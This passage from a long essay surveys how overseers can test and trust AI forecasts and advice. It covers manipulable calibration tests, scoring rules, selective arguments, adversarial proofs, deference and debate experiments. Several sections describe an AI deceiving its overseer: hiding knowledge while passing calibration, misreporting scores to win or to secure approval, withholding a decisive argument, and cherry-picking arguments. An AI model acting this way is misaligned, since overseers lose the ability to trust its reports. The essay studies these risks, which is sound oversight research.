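Most overseers will have a deadline, in which case additivity makes no difference. With 1,000 patients there are only finitely many possible records, and Sandroni's theorem applies whether or not opinions merge. An overseer who can wait indefinitely can also ask what the AI would have forecast after results that never occurred. This is easier with an AI than with a person because the overseer can show different results to different copies. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent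 Tests*, found that tests using such hypothetical forecasts can resist manipulation. Shmaya proved that tests using only the forecasts actually made can't resist it if they must pass every true expert. But Foster and Vohra note that the tests that resist manipulation can take an extremely long time to fail an ignorant forecaster, and that the time depends on the forecaster.

These theorems concern a forecaster who pretends to know something. Overseers of advanced AI may worry more about a system that knows a great deal and hides it. Hiding knowledge is easier than faking it. An AI that knows exactly which drugs harm the liver can say 10% for every drug and be calibrated if one drug in ten is harmful. It can also lie about only one drug. If it has correctly given 10% to 100 drugs, 10 of them harmful, and then gives 10% to another drug that it knows is harmful, the observed frequency of harm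 rises only to 10.9%, which no calibration test could distinguish from chance.

The test results also depend only on the forecasts, not on how the forecaster arrived at them. A manipulator with no beliefs about the drug may pass, and an AI that updates perfectly from a bad prior may fail. In Pomatto and colleagues' framework, an honest forecaster has a high probability of passing according to its own beliefs, which may be wrong. A pass is therefore weak evidence of sound updating even when the forecaster reports honestly.

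### Restricting the theories

A tester can make manipulation harder by limiting what the forecaster may say. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) shows when this works. Suppose everyone agrees that each patient independently has the same chance of raised enzymes, and only the rate is unknown. The tester imagines a Bayesian who considers every rate equally likely. The forecaster announces a rate and passes if that rate gave the actual record a higher probability than the imaginary Bayesian did.

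With 1,000 patients, an expert who knows the rate passes about 99% of the time. A forecaster who guesses must come within about four percentage points of the observed share to pass. Averaged over all possible rates, no guess passes more than about 8% of the time, so for any way of guessing there is some true rate at which it passes no more often than that. Without the restriction to a single rate, the forecaster could repeat the trick with the three patients by picking one record at random, calling it impossible, and giving every other record slightly more probability than the Bayesian does.

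Pomatto proves that a set of theories is testable exactly when some prior over the set leads to predictions very different from those of every theory in it. The Bayesian who averages over all rates meets this condition, because after enough patients its predictions are very different from those of someone who was sure of one rate from the start. The condition fails if every theory is within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of one best guess. An overseer who trusts a standard model and wants an AI to choose among small corrections to it will therefore have trouble detecting bluffing.

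The restriction can also rule out the true theory. An overseer who insists on a single rate would reject an AI that correctly noticed the rate rising from one batch of the drug to the next. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, allow a much wider set of theories, those whose long-run frequencies a forecaster could learn from data. The forecaster has to name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction, and the tester then checks that prediction.

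An overseer can also use their own prior as the benchmark. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) describes a test in which the forecaster must eventually assign the observed outcomes a higher probability than the tester did. Their forecasts must also differ enough that the sum of the squared differences grows without limit. Otherwise, a forecaster could make risky forecasts until they were ahead and then copy the tester forever. Under the tester's prior, an ignorant forecaster is certain to fail, and a true expert fails only if the tester would have learned the true probabilities quickly without help.

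This test suits an overseer who disagrees with an AI, because the AI has to do better than the overseer's own prior. If the true rate is 30% and the overseer starts from a Beta(1,9) prior, the squared difference between the overseer's forecasts and an expert's shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of patients. The sum of these squared differences still grows without limit, so the expert passes even though the overseer would eventually have learned the rate. But nobody can confirm at any date that the sum will keep growing, and the guarantee against bluffing holds only under the overseer's prior.

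### Comparing forecasters

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, show that adding a second forecaster can make testing work, as long as one of the two knows the true probabilities. The tester needs no prior knowledge of those probabilities, and the test reaches any desired reliability in a fixed, finite time. According to *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017), either the test identifies the informed forecaster or the two sets of forecasts are close.

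Adding a rival changes the game because Nature's random choices now matter. Suppose Nature tosses a fair coin for each patient to decide whether the chance of raised enzymes is 20% or 80%. A lone forecaster can say 50% every time, which is correct for someone who can't see the coin. A rival who sees each toss will say 20% or 80%. If 40 of the first 50 patients turn out as the rival thought more likely, the rival has given the record about 15,000 times as much probability as the first forecaster. An ignorant forecaster rarely gets far ahead of an informed rival, since the chance that the ignorant forecaster's probability for the record is ever 20 times the rival's is at most 1 in 20.

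In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) instead check whether each forecaster is calibrated given what the others said. A true expert passes this test no matter what the other forecasters do. Collina and colleagues apply a similar check to successive reports in a conversation.

These methods need at least one informed forecaster. Foster and Vohra report Olszewski and Sandroni's result that if none of the forecasters knows the truth, they can all pass such a test independently, whatever happens. The forecasters must also be unable to predict each other. If an AI knows both the comparison rule and its rival's method, the rival's forecasts are part of a test the AI knows, and Sandroni's theorem applies again. Two copies of one model are therefore poor rivals. An overseer with their own expertise would be a better rival, at least on questions where they know the probabilities.

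### Limits on computing power

The minimax argument proves that a winning strategy exists but doesn't show that anyone could carry it out. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) constructs a test that takes little computation to run but is extremely hard to manipulate. The tester reads the outcomes, coded as zeros and ones, as a large number followed by a list of possible prime factors. The forecaster fails if the listed factors are correct but it gave them a probability below $\varepsilon$ after seeing the number.

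A true expert rarely fails, because if the correct factors really had a probability below $\varepsilon$, they would rarely appear. But Nature might always produce the correct factors, so to be safe, an ignorant forecaster would have to give them a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ for every number. Anyone could then factor a number by drawing about $1/\varepsilon$ lists, on average, from the forecaster's probabilities. Fortnow and Vohra consider a fast method of factoring unlikely, since much commercial cryptography relies on factoring being slow.

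Checking a factorization takes far less work than finding one, so an overseer can run this test on an AI that has much more computing power. Fortnow and Vohra also give a harder version in which the forecaster has to act as the prover in an interactive proof, where a powerful party convinces a much weaker one that a statement is true. They conclude that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to practical forecasting, which seems too strong. Every forecaster passes their factoring test if the outcomes never contain a correct factorization, and records of liver damage won't contain one. Overseers are much more likely to check calibration, which is easy to achieve. Collina and colleagues describe a practical way to make any model approximately calibrated.

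### Rewarding honest reports

An overseer could also try to give the AI a reason to be honest. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who wants the best expected score should report exactly what they believe. The Brier score is an example. If an AI believes the probability of harm is $p$ but reports $r$, its expected penalty is

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = p(1-p) + (r-p)^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only if the AI reports what it believes. An AI that believes an event is 90% likely but reports 10% raises its expected penalty from 0.09 to 0.73. The rule works for any prior, so it doesn't favour an AI that agrees with the overseer.

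Sandroni's theorem also applies to tests that use proper scoring rules. Foster and Vohra explain that these rules are good for comparing two forecasters but can't validate a single forecaster when the tester doesn't understand the subject. A Brier score of 0.25 is the best possible for tosses of a fair coin and terrible for sunrises, and the tester doesn't know which of these the drug resembles.

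How the overseer uses the scores can also undo the incentive to report honestly. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that when only the top scorer wins a contest, forecasters are rewarded for misreporting that raises their chance of winning, even if it worsens their expected score. Suppose ten AIs all believe that a drug has a 60% chance of being harmful, and nine of them say so. If the tenth also says 60%, it has a one in ten chance of winning a random tie-break. If it says 61%, it wins outright whenever the drug is harmful, which it expects 60% of the time, and its expected penalty rises by only 0.0001. A developer who keeps whichever model scored best on a few questions is running this kind of contest.

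An AI may also care about something other than its score. If it wanted regulators to approve the drug, it might accept the extra penalty of 0.64 for reporting 10% instead of 90%. The overseer could increase the penalties, but would have to know how much the AI valued approval.

However, scoring rules can supply what the earlier checks lacked if the AI cares only about its score. The overseer can ask for the probability of harm before and after the laboratory result and score both answers once the truth is known. Honest answers give the AI its best expected score each time, so the overseer learns its real prior and posterior and can calculate the likelihood ratio it used. If a drug's effects take ten years to appear, the AI would have to care about a score that it won't receive for ten years. The overseer can score a forecast of the laboratory result within days, but this shows only how likely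 the AI thought a positive result was overall. To learn how likely the AI thinks a positive result is if the drug is harmful, the overseer would need samples of drugs already known to be harmful, and the AI would have to be unable to tell that these were the ones being scored.

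## Arguments and information the overseer lacks

A scoring rule can give an AI a reason to report its beliefs honestly, but the overseer may still not know what those beliefs are based on. People consult AI systems largely for information they lack and arguments they would miss. In *Adequate oversight*, an essay from February 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined an overseer and an agent who are both perfect Bayesians but have different priors and evidence. The agent chooses the action it expects the overseer to value most.

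### The mixed expectation

Let $f(a)$ be how good action $a$ turns out to be, and let $E^0$ and $E^1$ be the evidence that the overseer and the agent have. The agent maximizes

$$\sum_{E^0} \mathbb{E}^0\left[f(a) \mid E^0\right] \times P^1\left(E^0 \mid E^1\right)$$

The sum runs over all the evidence the overseer might have. For each possibility, the first factor is the value the overseer would put on the action, and the second is the agent's probability that the overseer has that evidence. The agent therefore uses its own prior to predict what the overseer knows and the overseer's prior to value the action.

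Suppose an AI has to recommend whether to approve the drug. Approving a harmless drug is worth 1, approving a harmful one is worth −4, and withholding approval is worth 0. The physician has seen the liver test result and the AI hasn't. After a positive result, she puts the chance of harm at 31% and values approval at −0.54. After a negative one, she puts it at 2.7% and values approval at 0.86. The AI's prior chance of harm is 50%, so it gives the two results equal probability and averages her two values to get a mixed expectation of 0.16. It therefore recommends approval, although approval is worth −1.5 by its own prior.

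Christiano finds this acceptable when the overseer is better informed. Here the physician has all the evidence the AI has, so her valuation takes account of everything either of them knows. The AI's prior affects its advice only through its forecast of the test result, which she can check.

The method fails when the AI thinks of arguments that the overseer hasn't. Suppose both know that the test was negative, and the AI then works out from the drug's chemistry that the liver may turn the drug into a poison. This argument multiplies the AI's odds of harm by 36, raising its probability of harm from 20% to 90%. If the physician heard the argument and gave it the same weight, her probability would rise from 2.7% to 50%, and she would value approval at −1.5. But she hasn't heard it, so she still values approval at 0.86, and the AI recommends a drug that it believes is dangerous. The AI has no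 incentive to tell her, because the best value it could then get from her would fall from 0.86 to 0, for withholding approval. The problem is the missing argument rather than their different priors, since she would reject the drug on her own prior if she knew the argument.

### Why thinking is not updating

This couldn't happen to a perfect Bayesian who knew the same chemistry as the AI. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain why in *Logical Induction* (2016). Suppose a computer is calculating whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who knows the program can work out the answer without observing anything new. But probability theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because any statement implies a true mathematical statement. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit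 as of 1 + 1 = 2. The theory doesn't allow for someone who hasn't worked it out yet, so it doesn't determine how much an argument should change the physician's beliefs.

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a standard for reasoners who need time to think. The reasoner gives a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises them daily, while a slow theorem-prover supplies it with proven statements. Each probability acts as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. If the reasoner priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy a share every day and make unlimited profits from a limited stake. The reasoner is called a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can exploit its prices like this. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this standard.

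A logical inductor's probability for any statement converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying at a low price and selling at a high one. The probability approaches 1 if the axioms prove the statement and 0 if they refute it. So two logical inductors with the same axioms will eventually agree about each statement the axioms can prove or refute, however different their initial probabilities were. They may also agree long before there is a proof. For example, if the late digits of π are hard to predict, both will learn to assign a probability of about 10% to a distant digit being a 7.

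These guarantees have no useful deadline. Garrabrant and colleagues show that changing a logical inductor's beliefs on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. An inductor could assign every statement zero probability on the 23rd day and still meet the standard. Two inductors could therefore disagree completely about a provable statement for a million days. If the axioms can neither prove nor refute a statement, each inductor settles on a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and the standard doesn't require those probabilities to match. An overseer who still disagrees with an AI after a month of thinking can't conclude from this theory that either of them has reasoned badly.

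### Selected arguments

The AI could give the physician its arguments, but she would then have to consider how it chose them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) discusses a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer mentions that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. Everything he says is true, but he leaves out other facts.

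Suppose an AI gives the physician five arguments that the drug is harmful. Each argument the AI examines has a 5 in 9 chance of pointing towards harm if the drug is harmful and a 4 in 9 chance if it isn't, independently of the others. An argument for harm therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.25, and five seem to multiply the odds of harm by 1.25^5, or about 3. That is correct if the AI examined exactly five arguments and would have reported them whichever way they pointed. But it may have examined more and picked five that point towards harm to show her, which it would do whenever it found at least five.

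| Arguments the AI examined | Likelihood ratio when it shows five for harm | Physician's probability of harm, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.05 | 25% |
| 10 | 1.56 | 15% |
| 20 | 1.02 | 10% |
| 400 | 1.00 | 10% |

With 400 arguments to choose from, the AI was almost certain to find five for harm even if the drug is harmless, and it could have found five for the opposite conclusion just as easily. The physician therefore learns almost nothing from the five, although each is sound. Showing her more arguments may not help. If she ignored how the AI had selected them, 50 arguments would seem to multiply the odds of harm by about 70,000, but an AI that had examined 400 could almost certainly find 50 even if the drug is harmless.

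She would learn far more from the complete tally. If 220 of the 400 arguments point towards harm and 180 away from it, the likelihood ratio is 1.25 to the power of 40, or about 7,500. If the numbers are reversed, the ratio is about 1 in 7,500. She could have seen the same five arguments in either case.

LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* notes that selected evidence can still be useful if the recipient takes the selection into account. If the physician knew that the AI had examined 20 arguments and wanted to convince her, and it still produced fewer than five, that would be strong evidence that the drug was harmless, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.06. But she needs to know roughly how many arguments the AI examined and what it was trying to show. She usually has to rely on the AI's own account of both, unless a second AI has an incentive to find what the first left out, as in a debate.

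### What a proof checker certifies

Selection doesn't weaken a valid proof, because a false statement has no valid proof from true axioms. This holds even if the AI tried 10,000 other proofs first or wanted the statement to be true. A proof checker is a program that confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps, without using anyone's prior. Once the checker accepts the proof, an overseer who gave the statement a 1% chance of being true and one who gave it 90% should both become almost certain of it. AI systems produced computer-checked proofs in 2026, and people can rely on those results without knowing what the systems believed.

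The overseer still has to judge whether the formal statement answers their question. Suppose an AI offers a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. A checker can confirm that the proof is valid, but the overseer has to know whether the statement allows an outside force to act on the fluid, and whether their question does too. A proof leaves much more to judge when the question is about a drug. An AI could prove that a mathematical model of the liver implies damage, but the physician would still have to decide whether to believe the model, and her prior would affect that decision.

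The checker may also contain an error. An error that nobody would hit by accident poses little risk when the prover is honest, but an AI that searches for errors may find it. Keeping the checker simple reduces this risk, as does running the proof through a second checker that someone else wrote.

Proofs can even mislead people about unproved statements. *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, an essay on logical uncertainty, describes a mathematician who treats each new theorem as ordinary Bayesian evidence. The mathematician starts by giving a conjecture a 50% chance of being true. An adversary finds a theorem that the mathematician hasn't seen and would consider only 50% likely if the conjecture were true. The adversary then proves that the conjecture implies the theorem, which is trivial because any statement implies a true theorem. This rules out the 25% chance that the conjecture is true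 and the theorem false. That leaves 25% for the conjecture and 50% against it, so the conjecture's probability falls to one-third.

Each such proof halves the odds, and after ten of them the conjecture's probability is below 0.1%. The essay shows that the adversary can always find another theorem that works, if a computer can calculate the mathematician's probabilities and the mathematician gives no theorem a probability of zero. The adversary can use a similar trick to raise the conjecture's probability. The adversary never lies in doing this, and every proof would pass a checker.

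The mathematician errs by updating on the theorems' content without considering why the adversary chose them. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a remedy by Sam Eisenstat, in which the mathematician has a prior over the whole sequence of statements that someone might show them. They then update on the fact that a particular statement came next. Any statement that is still open has some chance of coming next, so its probability never falls below that chance, whatever the adversary does. The mathematician's beliefs also converge to values that don't depend on the order of the proofs. But the chances of coming next can't sum to more than 1, so they must be tiny for nearly all statements. A comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out that an adversary can therefore still push the probabilities of most statements close to 0 or 1.

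### Adopting an opinion unchecked

Most questions can't be settled by proof, and an overseer often can't reconstruct the AI's search. They may still decide to adopt its opinion, as patients do with doctors. The simplest rule, called Reflection, is to adopt an expert's probabilities on learning them. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, show that this rule fails for experts who doubt their own expertise. Suppose an AI is 70% sure that it is the best available judge. An overseer who assumes that it is the best judge and copies all its opinions would have to be 70% sure of this, because the AI is, and also 100% sure, because they have assumed it.

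A popular repair, New Reflection, is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that it was the expert. This removes the contradiction but permits deference to an expert who is reliably wrong. Dorst and colleagues give the example of an expert who always assigns 20% to whichever of two possibilities is true. If this expert learned that it was the expert, it could work out the truth, so it satisfies New Reflection even though anyone who bet on its stated opinions would always lose.

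Dorst and colleagues instead say that you defer to an expert if you would rather use their probabilities than your own for any decision, while keeping your own goals. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. For every quantity $X$ and every threshold $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{overseer}}\left[X \mid \text{AI's estimate of } X \ge t\right] \ge t$$

If the overseer learns only that the AI's estimate is at least 80, their own estimate should become at least 80 too. This condition has to cover quantities as well as yes-or-no questions, because someone can trust an expert's probability for every event and still expect to lose on a bet that the expert is sure to accept. A computer search found such a case.

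Dorst and colleagues also prove that Total Trust is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than your own by every reasonable measure. Expecting them to be more accurate by one measure isn't enough. Suppose an AI has seen the liver test and the physician hasn't. It reports 31% after a positive result, which is correct by her prior, but 0% after a negative one, when it should say 2.7%. She expects it to have a Brier score of about 0.075, which is better than the 0.09 she expects from always saying 10%. But if approving a harmful drug does 50 times as much harm as approving a harmless one does good, she would withhold approval, while the AI would approve after every negative test. She expects its decisions to do more harm than good. An overseer who chooses an AI by its average Brier score may therefore choose a worse adviser for high-stakes decisions.

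An AI can update soundly, know more than the overseer and still not deserve deference. Suppose again that only the AI has seen the test, and that it starts at 50% and updates perfectly. When it reports 80%, the physician should move to only 31%, so Total Trust fails. If a harmful drug does as much harm as a harmless one does good, she expects to do better by approving the drug without a test than by letting the AI decide. The AI's report could still help her at higher stakes, if she used the conversion formula to replace its prior with her own.

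Conversely, an overseer may be right to defer to an AI that updates badly. Suppose the AI starts at 10%, like the physician, but underreacts, moving to 25% after a positive result (the correct figure is 31%) and to 5% after a negative one (the correct figure is 2.7%). Both reports lie between her 10% and the correct figure, so whatever the stakes of approving the drug, the AI will make either the same decision as she would or a better one.

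An overseer can defer to an AI only if they already have beliefs about how the AI's opinions relate to the truth on that kind of question. *Local Trust*, an essay based on Dorst and colleagues' paper, describes a weather forecaster whose judgement you trust about rain, though perhaps not about anything else. You start out 40% confident that it will rain. Learning that she is at least 75% confident raises your confidence to 75%, but learning that she is exactly 75% confident raises it only to 70%. You would rather let her decide for you than rely on your own 40%, but you would do better still to hear her figure and correct it, which requires knowing how often it rains when she says 75%.

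An overseer can learn such things from outcomes, or by checking the AI's claims where possible. Garrabrant and colleagues compare a logical inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them. They prove that if a source can quickly generate an endless list of provable statements, a logical inductor eventually learns to believe each new one, even if proving it would take far longer than the inductor has. But nobody can say how many claims this will take, and the theorem requires every claim to be provable, so it doesn't protect an overseer from an AI that makes a thousand true claims, all of which the overseer checks, and then a false one that is too hard to check.

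## Experiments with judges who hold different beliefs

In a debate, two AI advisers argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They expected lying to be harder than refuting a lie, so if one adviser invents or leaves out something, the other should expose it. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one adviser, who is assigned the correct answer about half the time. Several recent experiments used judges whose beliefs differed before they heard any argument.

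### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges assessed claims that the researchers could check against scientific articles, such as that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played all the advisers and could cite both reliable sources and misinformation. Each session had three rounds, in which the judge could question the advisers. Before and after each session, judges said whether the claim was true and how confident they were.

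There were 448 sessions of each kind. The table shows how often the judges were right.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. Its advantage over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges only because consultancy lowered their accuracy and raised the sceptics'. The advantage among sceptics was not statistically significant (p = 0.2), and neither was the difference between the two groups (p = 0.13). These results are weak evidence that debate works better for judges with one kind of prior than another.

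The two groups were also almost equally accurate at the start, so knowing a judge's general outlook helped little in predicting their prior on any particular claim. For example, someone who distrusts vaccines can still judge correctly whether talking produces droplets that stay in the air.

The comparison with consultancy has another weakness. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and more carefully selected, which could account for part of debate's lead. This matters less for the 7-point gain, which compares the same judges before and after a debate.

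### Who changed their minds

Most people already had opinions about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) instead used scientific and technical subjects that few people know well. Each of its 507 judgments came from a different person, and about half of these people started with a false general belief, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers then asked a more specific question, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely funded some research and lost interest. Claude Opus 4.5 played the advisers.

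Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who consulted a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The gain is statistically significant, but 57.6% isn't far above chance. Each question had two possible answers, so judges who tossed a coin instead of relying on their opinions would have scored about 50%. The judges got 53 of 92 answers right, and coin tossing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Looking at which judges switched answers gives better evidence. A judge who responds well to arguments should switch more often after starting wrong than after starting right, and we can calculate both rates from the published results.

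| Judges | Set-up | Switched after starting right | Switched after starting wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | Debate | 13% | 43% |
| | Consultancy | 36% | 42% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical | Debate | 17% | 46% |
| | Consultancy | 25% | 49% |
| Carro and colleagues, all | Debate | 11% | 35% |
| | Consultancy | 44% | 41% |

In the COVID-19 experiment, debate corrected wrong judges no more often than consultancy did, but it misled fewer of the judges who had started with the right answer. In 76 consultancy sessions, the consultant argued for the wrong answer to a mainstream judge who had started with the right one, and the judge switched in 46 of them. Having an opposing adviser seems to have prevented much of this switching. In the consultancy sessions on unfamiliar science, people switched about equally often whether they had started right or wrong, so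 the adviser's arguments changed their minds without making them more accurate.

The same calculation shows that people with false general beliefs were hardly any easier to correct than people with correct ones. Of those who began with the wrong specific answer, 36% switched after the debate if their general belief was false and 33% if it was correct. Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people with false general beliefs and from 61.7% to 70.2% among the others, though neither gain was significant alone. The first gain was larger mainly because that group contained twice as many people with an answer to correct. After the debate, most people with false general beliefs still gave the wrong answer.

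Strong priors were harder to shift, as Bayes' rule predicts. Among Rahman and colleagues' judges who started with a wrong answer, 62% of those with less than 40% confidence in it switched after a debate, compared with only 33% of those with 70% confidence or more.

Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate. Their Brier score fell from 0.272 to 0.231, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. After consultancy, in which judges heard only one adviser, the score rose from 0.266 to 0.335, further above that 0.25 baseline.

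### Related questions and group votes

Carro and colleagues tested whether 89 people who read a debate on one question could use what they learned to answer a different question on the same subject. For example, someone convinced that the United States banned an existing kind of passenger flight should also conclude that supersonic airliners existed, which should help them judge whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was carrying passengers or making a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question before the debate and 58.4% on the second question after it. The second figure was not significantly above chance.

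The researchers nevertheless suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, because people who answered a related question were about as accurate as those who answered the question debated. But the margin of error on that comparison was roughly 14 points in either direction, so it could easily hide a large difference. An overseer would want a firmer answer, because a judge who accepts the conclusion of a debate but leaves related beliefs unchanged may end up with contradictory beliefs.

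Combining judges' votes produced the most accurate verdicts. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and counted their votes. When they gave more weight to confident judges, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With equal votes, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Some of the advantage of combining votes is arithmetic, since a majority of three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time will be right about 65% of the time. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of a group shares, and when most members had started with a false general belief, the weighted vote was right only 44% of the time, even after the debate.

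In a separate condition, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups. The discussion didn't make them more accurate: they were right 63.0% of the time before it and 62.2% after.

### Advisers who can change sides

Debaters can't concede, even when the other side is right. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a method that allows them to. Two AI advisers independently answer hard multiple-choice questions, and the researchers keep the questions on which the advisers disagree and one of them is right. The advisers then look for the crux, the premise or step of reasoning on which their disagreement depends. For up to five turns, each reads the other's argument and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. A judge reads the exchange and gives a verdict.

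The judges were two small language models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, and no people took part. On 620 expert-level questions, the judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate. They scored 57.0% when the two advisers wrote their arguments without seeing each other's, and about 20% with no help. Because one adviser was always right, choosing between them at random would have scored 50%, so the debates did not help these judges tell which adviser to believe.

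But the judge contributed almost nothing to the new method's success. The advisers came to agree on at least 96% of questions, and when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Sometimes both advisers settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, and the judge was then unlikely to notice. As in Aumann's theorem, agreement doesn't show that anyone reasoned well. An overseer who ignored the discussion and always took the stronger adviser's first answer would have been right 64.6% of the time.

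The method's advantage also reversed with more capable judges, who did about 3 points better with debate. And Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are broadly honest, which is one of the things an overseer would want to establish. The experiment looked only at disagreements between advisers, but looking for a crux could also be useful when the overseer is one of the parties, since it might show whether the overseer and the AI differ over a prior or over how to read the evidence.

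### What the advisers believe

An adviser assigned to a side may be arguing for something it would otherwise reject. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether this affects who wins a debate. They asked four language models 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which every model's opinion stayed stable when they reworded the question. The models then debated each other, with another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. All four won more often when they argued for their own opinion.

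This seems to support the researchers' interpretation that lying is harder than telling the truth, but the judge may have shared the advisers' opinions. It chose the same side of a given question in 78% to 86% of repeated trials, even though the researchers varied which models were arguing. If language models tend to hold similar moral opinions, the side an adviser believes will often be the side the judge already favours. Testing human judges with known and varied beliefs would help separate these explanations.

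A judge can't identify insincere arguments by their quality. When GPT-5-chat compared arguments that the same model had made for and against its own opinion, it usually rated the arguments against that opinion as clearer and more relevant.

In some of the debates, the researchers first described a judge who disagreed with the model, then let the model choose a side. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they also rarely abandoned their own opinion when they had no description of the judge. An overseer who reveals a prior may therefore hear arguments for it that the AI would not otherwise have made. Assigning sides prevents this. In a version of the COVID-19 experiment with AI judges, telling the debaters what the judge believed barely changed accuracy (78.5% with the information and 77.3% without).

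### Judges who trust the AI

An overseer also has a prior about the AI's reliability. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 people checked GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. GPT-4 was right on 75% of them, and participants knew it was usually right. For each question they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer, spent about 20 minutes researching it online and gave a final probability. Half the participants also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

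The suggestions didn't help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 74% of the time. Participants could have done as well by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave. More worryingly, their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those were wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and concluded it must be right.

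That reasoning makes sense. Suppose an overseer starts out 75% confident in an answer, and expects research to turn up a contradiction 40% of the time if the answer is wrong and 10% of the time if it is right. Finding nothing should raise their confidence to about 82%, and finding a contradiction should lower it to about 43%. So an overseer who updates correctly will often become more confident in a wrong answer. But their average confidence across many wrong answers should fall, here to about 66%. The average should fall for any prior, as long as the overseer is right about how often research exposes errors.

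The participants' average rose, so something other than their priors was probably wrong, whatever those priors were. Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Another explanation is that the participants had a misspecified signal model and overestimated what a layperson could discover about surgery in 20 minutes. Experts thought only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions on the questions it got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. GPT-4 got only 12 questions wrong, and these may have been unusually misleading.

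### Judges who resemble the AI

Using an AI as the judge creates the opposite danger to a clash of priors, which is that the overseer may share the system's mistakes. To measure this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

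Two models that each get 90% of true-or-false questions right will agree 82% of the time by chance, mostly because both are right. If they actually agree 91% of the time, their similarity is 0.09 divided by 0.18, or 0.5. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give each option as well as their final choices.

Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models deserve high marks and also tend to resemble accurate judges. But correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers correct for a smaller model from its own family and 67% for Llama-3.1-70B, even though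 the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

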